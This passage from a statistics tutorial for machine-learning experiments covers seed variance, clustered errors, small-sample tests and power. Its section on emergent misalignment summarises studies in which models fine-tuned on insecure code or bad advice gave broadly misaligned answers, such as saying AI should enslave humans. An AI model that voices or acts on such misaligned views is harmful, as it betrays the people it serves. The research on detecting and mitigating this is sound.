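Most of the networks in those experiments started from random weights, so a single run covered all of their training. Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text in an enormous collection of writing. In fine-tuning, a much shorter stage, developers train it further on a particular task or way of answering. Researchers who study how fine-tuning goes wrong usually start from one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

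This puts an extra layer above the fine-tuning run. Suppose an experimenter has P pretraining runs, fine-tunes each one F times, gives every resulting model the same prompts, and samples several answers to each prompt, since a model picks its words partly at random. A prompt plays the part of a level, and a sampled answer plays the part of an episode. The average over all the answers then has variance

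V(pretraining)/P + V(fine-tuning)/(PF) + terms for prompts and sampled answers

If every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained model, P is 1 and the first term keeps its full size however many fine-tuning runs there are. The experimenter can't estimate this term, because every run shares whatever is peculiar to that pretrained model. The spread between fine-tuning seeds, which careful papers report, doesn't include this term.

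Whether fine-tuning runs can all start from the same pretrained model depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give harmful answers, more fine-tuning runs of GPT-4o are the right evidence. But a hundred such runs test only one pretrained model, which is too few to show that fine-tuning on insecure code has this effect on language models in general.

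### One hundred fine-tunings of the same BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test of 9,815 examples. They all got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

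The team then tested the models on sentences where shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly imply that the doctor paid the actor. Models can do well on ordinary examples with such a shortcut, so it works like a proxy goal, and the sentences on which it fails serve as distinguishing levels. On these, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On sentences that only swapped subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

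The seed mattered more for some kinds of sentences than others. On passive sentences like the one about the doctor, no model scored above 4%, so one run would have been enough to show that this training leads to the shortcut. The mean and standard deviation give an intraclass correlation of about 0.07 for all word-overlap sentences and 0.19 for those with swapped subjects and objects. At 0.19, test sentences from one model, however many there are, provide no more information about the fine-tuning procedure than about five independent ones.

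All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so the average of 28% is for that one copy of BERT. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too, but they didn't test it.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues. They found that sorting the models by their use of the word-overlap shortcut gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by loss basin. A basin is a region of weights with low training loss, and two models lie in different basins if the loss rises on the way from one to the other. Fine-tuning runs from one starting point can therefore end in distinct places. (The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found among copies of one pretrained model appeared only for some mixtures of training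 data.)

The pretrained model also affects how much fine-tuning runs differ on ordinary tests. Jordan fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. He estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so the larger model's variance was about 100 times as high.

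### Artifacts and procedures

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT from scratch 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, and released all 25 models. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They distinguish between an artifact, which is one particular trained model, and a procedure, which is the architecture, data, initialization scheme and loss function that produced it. An experiment on the commonly downloaded BERT supports conclusions about that artifact, but those conclusions may not apply to the procedure.

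Their main example is gender bias in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly a system's choices correlated with the actual share of women in each of 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, although accuracy was fairly consistent, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. Testing only one copy of BERT could therefore have made the procedure look nearly unbiased or badly biased.

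They then tested an intervention that swaps the pronouns in some of the training text. In one version, each of the 25 pretrained models continued training for 50,000 steps on the altered text, which lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The comparison was paired, since each treated model had an untreated original. Pairing is more promising here than when two arms share only a random seed, because each pair shares two million steps of training.

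In the other version, they pretrained 25 new models on altered text from the beginning. The average correlation was 0.06 lower than with the shorter treatment. To test this difference, Sellam and colleagues used a bootstrap that can resample the pretraining runs, the test examples or both:

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value | Population the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 | New pretraining runs, tested on these 60 occupations |
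| Occupations only | 0.053 | New occupations, tested on these 25 models per arm |
| Both | 0.132 | New pretraining runs and new occupations |

All three rows use the same data, which strongly support the narrow claim about these occupations but only weakly support the broad one. Each pretrained model also had five pronoun systems trained on top of it from different seeds. The bootstrap averages these five first, applying Hurlbert's advice one level up, with the pretraining run as the unit.

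When comparing against a model that exists in only one copy, they recommend reporting where its score falls within the distribution of the other models' scores. They warn that this comparison can't support any claim about the variance of the single model's procedure.

### A study of 278 pretraining runs

The MultiBERTs took a lot of compute to train, and 25 runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution well. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, made many runs practical by using a tiny model and an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known map coordinates, divided into the Americas and the rest of the world. The pretraining text is a long list of statements about geometric relations, such as the distance between two cities. It identifies cities only by code numbers and never gives their coordinates, so the model has to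 infer the map from the relations.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came from the same group. The test mixed cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random answers would score 6%, and always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Yang and Park counted a model as generalizing if it scored above 20.5%.

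The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but test scores ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 of the 278 models passed the 20.5% threshold, and only 15 reached 30%. An experimenter who pretrained three models would have about a 47% chance of seeing none of them generalize, and might conclude that this kind of model can't generalize.

To compare the layers, they picked seven pretraining runs from across the range and fine-tuned each one 14 times with different data orders. Their labels in the table come from each run's first score.

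| Pretraining run | Lowest of 14 scores | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Good | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| Boundary | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
| Boundary | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Boundary | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Bad | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in these 98 scores. This overestimates the share for pretraining runs in general, because the seven were chosen to be far apart. One of them came from the "super" group, which has only 3 of the 278 members. Yang and Park therefore repeated the analysis with 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs and 10 fine-tuning seeds for each, and the share was 73.6%. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model.

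With these values, if an experimenter fine-tunes one pretrained model 100 times, the spread between the runs gives a standard error of 0.2 points. For a claim about the pretraining procedure, the standard error is 3.6 points, and more fine-tuning runs won't reduce it. Pretraining ten models and fine-tuning each once reduces it to 1.3 points. By the formula for the effective sample size, any number of fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model is equivalent to at most 1.36 independent runs of the whole process.

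The analysis divides the variance into only two layers. Each score is an average over test questions, so Yang and Park give no separate share for prompts or sampled answers, and any noise from these is mixed into the two layers. Each score is also the highest the model reached during fine-tuning, which inflates the scores. For example, two models from the "good" group peaked above 30% but ended at 25% to 27%.

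Training loss was a poor guide to which models would generalize. Pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.41 with the test score, so it explained 17% of the variance. Among the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two scored 30% or more, about what random selection would give. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint at which each first reached the same loss, the scores still ranged from 8% to 45%. Accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning also didn't help much, since the median model got 89% right but most models failed to generalize. The best predictor Yang and Park found was how easily a simple linear readout could extract the right angle from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The top tenth of models by this measure included 7 of the 15 that scored 30% or more.

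They also combined the initial weights of ten runs with each other's data orders to test whether good results came from the weights or the order. A run's score predicted neither how its weights did with other orders (r = −0.12) nor how its order did with other weights (r = 0.02). In the addition experiment by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, some initial weights did well under almost every order. An experimenter therefore can't assume that such weights exist.

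The pretraining seed does determine how the model represents the cities internally. Yang and Park trained two models that had scored below 10% to match the internal states of a "super" model. After fine-tuning, they scored 28% and 27%. When trained to imitate the super model's outputs instead, they scored 7%. Fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model start with the same internal representation, which would explain why their results are so similar.

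The models that fail here give wrong angles rather than pursuing an identifiable rival goal, so the study concerns generalization broadly rather than goal misgeneralization in particular. It is also unclear how far the shares of variance apply to real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned public Pythia models, which come from ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, to combine pairs of invented facts about 160 people. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller size and from 30% to 54% for the larger. If the test has one question per person, ten equally good small models could differ by up to 11 points by chance, so the range for the smaller size is weak evidence that the pretraining runs differ. The range for the larger size is about twice what chance would produce. Each model was fine-tuned only once in this comparison, so the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning can't be separated.

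### Emergent misalignment, seed by seed

The best-known recent case of unintended generalization in fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions on other subjects, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve a particular goal. The same counting problem still arises, because the fine-tuning data don't specify how to answer those other questions.

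The team replicated whole fine-tuning runs. They trained eight models on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, and five or six per condition to compare base models with instruction-tuned ones. To study how misalignment develops, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five seeds and plotted the average and the range across seeds. The other plots have bootstrapped 95% intervals, but they don't state in the main text whether they resampled models or answers.

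Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how widespread emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Every fine-tuned model completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code. Two models showed it with both seeds and three with only one. The other seven never did, according to the paper's table, although the text says six.

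| Model | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Seed 200 only |

The seed often seems to change the strength of the effect by a point or so, and the sizes of the gaps are more informative about this than the verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 gets the same verdict with both seeds, but its gaps differ by 1.36 points, more than those of any of the three models with inconsistent verdicts. Both of its gaps are large enough to be significant. In other rows, a gap of 0.99 counts as no misalignment while a gap of 1.00 counts as misalignment.

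The gap is larger with seed 200 in all five rows. By chance alone, the same seed would have the larger gap in every row one time in 16, so this may mean nothing. But if a seed gives every model the same order of training examples, one order may have been more harmful than the other, and the five models are then not independent evidence about the effect of the seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the gap grows with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 over 13 models (the 12 open models and GPT-4o). Because this is a claim about pretrained models, they were right to use one value per model, averaged over seeds. But the 13 models include both the base and instruction-tuned versions of some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B. These versions usually share a pretraining run, so there are fewer than 13 independent units.

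They propose stopping fine-tuning early as a mitigation. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code wasn't yet significantly worse than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint. With seven runs, the 95% interval for this share goes from 29% to 96%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the seven runs coming from only five models. The safe stopping point also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 would have ended up with a misaligned model.

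Betley and colleagues were more sceptical of early stopping, because in their five-seed experiment the coding skill kept improving after misalignment began to appear. The two studies used different pretrained models, so both conclusions could be right, but neither is a general fact about language models.

For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein used a lower learning rate instead, because outsiders can't access its checkpoints. The gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ and an effect size of 0.77 standard deviations. An effect of that size needs roughly 200 observations per arm to reach such a p-value, so the test must have used individual answers as its observations. The result is convincing evidence that these particular models differ, but measuring how reliably the lower learning rate helps would require repeated fine-tuning runs.

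Seeds matter much less when the training data strongly favor one outcome. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tried. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for fine-tuning runs that would avoid the effect by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong run with better alignment on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. This agrees with Yang and Park's finding that much of the outcome is already settled in the pretrained model. If so, a mitigation that works on ten fine-tuning seeds of one model could still fail on another model.

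### Error bars over questions

Evaluations of language models also have a clustering problem within each run, because they sample several answers to the same prompt. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. Each model answered 168 prompts eight times, for a total of 1,344 answers. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

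If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the 34.5% would be 1.3 points. But eight answers to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other, because some prompts elicit harmful answers more often than others. If the intraclass correlation within prompts is 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, and the 1,344 answers give about as much information as 300 independent ones. The standard error is then 2.8 points. If all eight answers to a prompt always agreed, it would be 3.7 points.

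The usual remedy is to cluster the errors by question, computing one average per question and treating the averages as the data. If several questions refer to the same passage or scenario, that becomes the cluster instead. When two models answered the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question, just as two experimental arms can be compared level by level when they share levels.

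Sampling more answers per question doesn't make up for having few questions. Betley and colleagues' main set has eight, chosen after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the misalignment rate was 20% on these questions but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. A standard error calculated from the eight questions would not have revealed this difference, because the difference came from how the questions were selected. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that published rates are sensitive to the small question set, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. They tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

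The same judge scores every run in an experiment. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 completions, the models agreed only moderately (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The judge used for the main results gave the same score 94% of the time when it repeated the scoring, so scoring the answers twice would do little to reveal its biases.

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the questions as random effects, as a mixed-effects model does, but it also assumes in advance how much they are likely to vary. A question with no misaligned answers out of eight gets an estimated rate somewhat above zero, because the other questions make a true rate of zero unlikely. The model gives a range of plausible values for the average rate that accounts for the limited number of both questions and answers.

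In their basic form, both methods treat the trained model as fixed and estimate how it would do on other questions of the same kind, so they don't account for variation between runs. In the example with the three advice datasets, clustering the errors by prompt helps determine whether the model trained on financial advice gives more misaligned answers than the one trained on medical advice. But there is only one fine-tuning run per dataset. If runs on the same data differed with a standard deviation of 5 points, two of them would typically differ by about 7 points, which is close to the observed gap of 7.7.

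An analyst can add layers for fine-tuning runs and pretraining runs to the hierarchical model, but the data must then provide information about the spread at each layer. Two fine-tuning seeds provide very little, so the width of the resulting interval will depend heavily on the spread the analyst assumed beforehand. With one pretrained model, the estimated spread between pretraining runs comes entirely from the analyst's assumption.

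## Tests and intervals when there are only a few runs

Hurlbert's advice to compute one mean per independent unit usually leaves a researcher with very few numbers. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) looked at 18 papers that trained agents to control a common set of simulated robots, all from a large machine learning conference in 2022. Eleven used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

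Suppose a researcher trains five agents with a standard recipe and five with an intervention, then tests each on 1,000 distinguishing levels. The control agents have proxy scores of 93%, 94%, 95%, 96% and 97%. Four of the treated agents score 3%, 4%, 6% and 7%, and the fifth scores 95%. The average is 95% for the control agents and 23% for the treated agents. The five analyses in the table all allow for differences between runs, but they give very different p-values for these data.

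| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test on the number of adopters | 0.048 |
| Permutation test on the proxy scores | 0.032 |
| Welch's t-test on the proxy scores | 0.016 |
| Logistic mixed model | About 0.001 |
| Cluster-robust errors without a correction for few runs | 0.000008 |

### Welch's t-test on run scores

The simplest analysis treats the ten proxy scores as the data. Welch's t-test divides the difference between the arm averages by its standard error:

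t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/R + s₂²/R)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances of the run scores in the two arms, and R is the number of runs per arm. The test compares t with a distribution whose tails are fatter when there is less information about the variances. Degrees of freedom measure this information, and when both arms have R runs, they equal (R − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴). The ordinary t-test always uses 2(R − 1) because it assumes that the arms have the same variance.

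In the example, t is 4.0. Nearly all the variance comes from the treated arm, so the test has only 4 degrees of freedom instead of 8, and the p-value is 0.016. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 22 to 122 points, although no difference can exceed 100. The interval assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't fit scores that bunch near the ends of their range.

The test also relies on the control arm's tiny sample variance. All five control runs adopted the proxy, but that result is compatible with a true adoption rate as low as 48%, so the control recipe may well produce some agents that ignore the proxy.

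### Permutation tests and Fisher's exact test

A permutation test applies the reasoning of Fisher's exact test to the scores themselves, without assuming a bell curve. The researcher calculates the difference between the group averages for each of the 252 ways of choosing five scores from ten, then counts how many of these differences are at least as large as the observed one in either direction. Eight are, so the p-value is 8/252, or 0.032.

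This p-value depends partly on differences that nobody cares about. The treated adopter scored 95%, in the middle of the control agents' scores. Had it scored 92%, the p-value would have been 0.008, and had it scored 98%, it would have been 0.048. Fisher's exact test counts only adopters, five in one arm and one in the other, so it gives 0.048 in all three cases. With five runs per arm, it is significant at the 0.05 level only when the adopters split 5 to 0, 5 to 1 or 4 to 0.

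Both tests keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% with any number of runs if the two arms have the same distribution of scores. But an intervention could change the distribution without changing the average. For example, the control agents might all pursue the proxy in about half of their episodes, while half of the treated agents always pursue it and the others never do. A permutation test on the averages may then wrongly find a difference more than 5% of the time. Mathieu and colleagues note the same limitation in their permutation-based method, which has a proven error rate with few runs for comparing distributions but not for comparing means.

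### Models of the individual episodes

A logistic mixed model uses every episode. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of pursuing the proxy divided by the probability of not pursuing it:

log-odds = intercept + arm effect + run effect

The run effects are draws from a normal distribution whose variance the software estimates. To test the intervention, the researcher fits the model with and without the arm effect and compares how probable the data are under each version. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* uses this method, called a likelihood-ratio test, but its basic model lacks the run effect needed here.

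Even when the model includes a run effect, the test relies on an approximation that needs many runs. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, also underestimates the run variance when there are few runs. This is why the p-value in the example is about 0.001, less than a tenth of the p-value from Welch's test. If all runs happen to give similar results, the model may in effect pool the episodes.

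A beta-binomial model replaces the normal distribution with a beta distribution. Each run has its own probability of pursuing the proxy, drawn from the beta distribution, and its number of proxy episodes follows a binomial distribution with that probability. When both parameters of the beta distribution are below 1, it is U-shaped, with most runs near 0% or 100%. This fits runs that settle on one goal or the other much better than a bell curve does, but estimating the distribution from five runs is still a problem.

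When every agent plays the same levels equally often, reducing each run to one score loses little information about the arms, and a mixed model adds little.

### Cluster-robust errors and the few-clusters problem

Economists often study a policy that a few states have adopted, using data on thousands of workers in each state. Their standard tool is the cluster-robust standard error, which allows outcomes within a cluster (here, a state) to be correlated in any way. It sums the prediction errors within each cluster before squaring, so errors in the same direction accumulate.

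When the clusters are an arm's R runs and each run has the same number of episodes, the uncorrected cluster-robust method sums the squared deviations of the run scores from the arm's average and divides by R² to get the squared standard error of that average. Welch's test divides the same sum by R(R − 1). The difference hardly matters with hundreds of runs, but with five the cluster-robust squared standard error is 20% smaller. The uncorrected method also uses the normal distribution's cut-off of 1.96, although the t-distribution's cut-off with 8 degrees of freedom is 2.31. Econometricians call this the few-clusters problem, and more episodes per run don't help.

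The usual software correction increases the variance slightly and uses a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For normally distributed scores with five runs per arm, this cuts the false-positive rate from 12% to about 6.5%. With three runs per arm, the corrected rate is still about 8%.

Another remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap. It takes each run's deviation from the overall average, as if the intervention had no effect, flips the signs of these deviations for randomly chosen runs, and recalculates the t statistic. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a statistic at least as large in absolute value as the observed one. With three runs per arm there are only 64 patterns, and they come in pairs whose t statistics differ only in sign, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. When scores cluster around two values,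 the bootstrap can also generate impossible scores. The overall average in the example is 59%, so flipping the deviation of an agent that scored 5% gives it a score of 113%.

The ordinary bootstrap has to resample whole runs, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends for nested data. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting differences. In the example, it runs from about 36 to 91 points and, unlike Welch's interval, contains no impossible values. But it is probably too narrow, because all five control runs were adopters, so no resampled control arm can include a non-adopter.

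### A Bayesian model with a stated prior

The hierarchical Bayesian version of the logistic model needs a prior for each of three parameters: the intercept, the arm effect and the standard deviation between runs. A prior is a distribution of the values the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. With only a few runs, the prior for the standard deviation matters most.

Suppose two arms of five runs each differ by 20 points. If the researcher is confident that runs vary by about 8 points, as Reveron-Fonseca's did, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, a quarter of the observed difference. If the researcher expects two clusters, with a standard deviation of about 40 points, the standard error is 25 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Stating the prior lets readers see how much the result depends on it. A good prior would come from earlier runs of the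 same recipe, and the researcher should repeat the analysis with a few other reasonable priors.

If runs clearly split into two groups, modeling adoption rates is simpler. Suppose every adoption rate between 0% and 100% is equally plausible in both arms. After five adopters in five control runs and one in five treated runs, the probability that the control recipe has the higher adoption rate is 99.2%. If the prior for each arm instead carries the weight of ten earlier runs, eight of them adopters, the probability falls to 96.2%. This prior influences the result because it counts for twice as many runs as the experiment has in each arm.

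These posterior probabilities don't mean the same thing as p-values, and a Bayesian analysis doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. To support a claim about that rate, a researcher can simulate experiments in which the intervention does nothing and count how often the analysis finds an effect.

### False-positive rates with 3 to 20 runs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) ran the main simulation study for reinforcement learning in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They drew scores for two algorithms with the same true average, applied six tests at the 0.05 level, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The scores came from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and from 192 real runs of each of two algorithms.

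Colas and colleagues found that the bootstrap had a very high false-positive rate unless there were more than 40 runs per arm. Welch's test was among the most robust, although its false-positive rate rose to about 10% in some settings with a skewed distribution, regardless of the number of runs. When the arms had two-peaked scores with unequal spreads, the false-positive rates of rank-based tests stayed above 10%. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01. An earlier paper from the same group, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), repeatedly split real runs of one algorithm, whose scores appeared to have two peaks, into two groups and tested for a difference. With few runs, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5% of the time.

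The table gives some of these rates, calculated directly, as the percentage of experiments with a useless intervention that come out significant at the 0.05 level. For normal scores, the figures assume equal variances in the arms and enough episodes per run to make noise in the run's score negligible. For two clusters, they assume that all adopters share one score and all non-adopters share another, and each figure is the sum of the probabilities of all the significant splits.

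| Analysis | Distribution of run scores | 3 runs per arm | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | Normal | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed model, likelihood-ratio test | Normal | 13% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Cluster-robust, uncorrected | Normal | 18% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Cluster-robust, uncorrected | Two clusters, 50% adopt | 22% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Welch's t-test | Two clusters, 50% adopt | 3.1% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
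| Welch's t-test | Two clusters, 80% adopt | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Fisher's exact test | Two clusters, 50% adopt | 0% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Fisher's exact test | Two clusters, 80% adopt | 0% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

(Bootstrap intervals that resample whole runs have roughly the same error rates as uncorrected cluster-robust errors when the scores are normal.)

Two clusters are therefore less of a problem for Welch's test than one might expect, as long as the intervention doesn't move the clusters. Equal averages then imply equal adoption rates, so the skewed or unequal distributions that caused trouble for Colas and colleagues can't arise when there is no effect. With five runs per arm, however, the test rarely gives a significant result, and for two clusters it is significant for exactly the same splits as Fisher's test.

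Colas and colleagues also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm, but this advice seems to come from how they implemented the test. An exact two-sided permutation test, which goes through every possible split of the runs, can never reach 0.05 with two or three runs per arm. Their version reached it in 30% of experiments with two runs per arm and a small true difference. Their rank-based Mann-Whitney test never reached significance with two or three runs, as it should. An exact permutation test doesn't produce excess false positives with few runs, though it has little power to detect real differences.

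### Later methods and corrections

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) moved the discussion from tests to intervals. It criticized published comparisons for reporting a single average or median across many tasks and ignoring the uncertainty from having few runs. Its bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task. When many tasks are pooled, five to ten runs per task are enough for the 95% intervals to be about right, but a single task needs 20 to 30. Most goal misgeneralization studies have at most a few environment families, so they are close to the single-task case.

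Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but the runs that adopt the proxy may be the outliers. If 4 of 20 runs adopt the proxy, the interquartile mean drops all four, and the arm looks the same as one in which no run did. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the well-known algorithm DQN had rare but catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tried, and they argue that dropping these runs hides a flaw in the algorithm.

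They also show how the t-interval and the bootstrap interval can both fail with ten runs. About 5% of DQN runs on a small navigation task did very badly, so there was a 60% chance that ten runs would include none of them. In such a sample, both intervals were narrow and missed the true average. An interval that makes almost no assumptions did contain it, but was so wide that detecting a difference took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. An intervention that reduces proxy adoption to 5% would pose the same problem, because a few treated runs would probably all look well behaved.

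AdaStop, from Mathieu and colleagues, lets a researcher add runs in batches. A researcher who applies an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will report a false effect too often, about 14% of the time with five looks at the data. AdaStop adjusts for the repeated looks and for comparing several algorithms at once. In one demonstration, five runs per algorithm were enough to tell SAC and PPO apart on one simulated robot. On another, the test reached its limit of 30 runs without finding a difference. Mathieu and colleagues describe this as the two performing equally, but 30 runs may have been too few to detect a difference.

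### Choosing a threshold for adoption

Fisher's test needs a rule that turns each proxy score into a yes or no. If the scores form two tight clusters, the exact rule hardly matters. In the example, any threshold between 7% and 93% gives five adopters in one group and one in the other, so the p-value doesn't change.

If the scores are spread out, classifying runs by a threshold discards much of the information. For normally distributed scores and a small effect, splitting the runs at the median loses about as much information as discarding 36% of them. A threshold one standard deviation from the average loses about as much as discarding 56%. Scores are therefore a better way to compare agents that succeed in some parts of a maze and fail in others.

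With five runs per arm and a threshold fixed in advance, Fisher's test gives a false positive at most 2.1% of the time. If the scores are spread out and the researcher tries every threshold after seeing them and keeps the one with the smallest p-value, the rate rises to 7.9%. The researcher also has to fix the rule for computing the score in advance, because a different rule can put the same CoinRun agent on the other side of the threshold.

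A sensible plan would call a run an adopter if it scores above 80%, a non-adopter if it scores below 20%, and mixed otherwise. The plan should also state how the main test counts mixed runs and what the researcher will do if there are many, such as comparing scores instead. Pilot runs can help to choose the cut-offs, provided they aren't counted in the main experiment.

### What to publish

In the example, the treated arm's average with a standard error would be 23% ± 18%, which fits none of its agents. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors because a standard error amounts to a confidence interval with a low, unstated confidence level. They recommend a proper confidence interval for claims about the average, and plots of individual runs.

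The standard deviation can be a poor summary of how scores vary between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. About 68% of the resulting score distributions differed significantly from a normal distribution, and some had two peaks. On one task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include them. Such a band always misses the smaller cluster when scores form two tight clusters of unequal size.

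Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th. This works well with 100 runs. With five runs, the range from the lowest to the highest score has an 8% chance of covering at least 90% of the agents the recipe would produce, and raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs. Colas and colleagues suggest showing every learning curve when there are fewer than about ten runs.

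The best main figure plots one dot per run, grouped by arm, with the threshold drawn as a line. A scatter plot of the scores on the two goals also shows which agents have simply lost their skill. The text should give the number of runs that started, finished and entered the analysis, since runs that crashed or never learned may not be a random sample. It should also state the test, the interval for the difference between the arms and any prior.

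## How many runs are needed to detect a change

A plot with one dot per run shows how much evidence an experiment produced, while a power calculation estimates this beforehand. The calculation relates the number of runs per arm, the size of the true difference, the test's false-positive rate and the probability of missing the difference. Given how much results vary between runs, any three of these determine the fourth.

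### Seeds, effect size and error rates

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues do this calculation for Welch's t-test. The test reports a difference when t exceeds a critical value. If two algorithms differ, the t-values of repeated experiments centre near the true difference divided by its standard error, instead of near zero. The probability of a miss is the share of these t-values that fall below the critical value. More seeds shrink the standard error, which moves the t-values further from zero and makes a miss less likely.

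"How Many Random Seeds?" compares two versions of DDPG on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the network's parameters. In a pilot with five seeds each, action noise gave an average return of 3,523 (standard deviation 1,341) and parameter noise gave 4,905 (standard deviation 990). Welch's test gave p = 0.1. If the true difference equals the observed 1,382, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds per algorithm and 19% of the time with ten. With ten seeds each, the observed difference was 1,633 and p = 0.0037.

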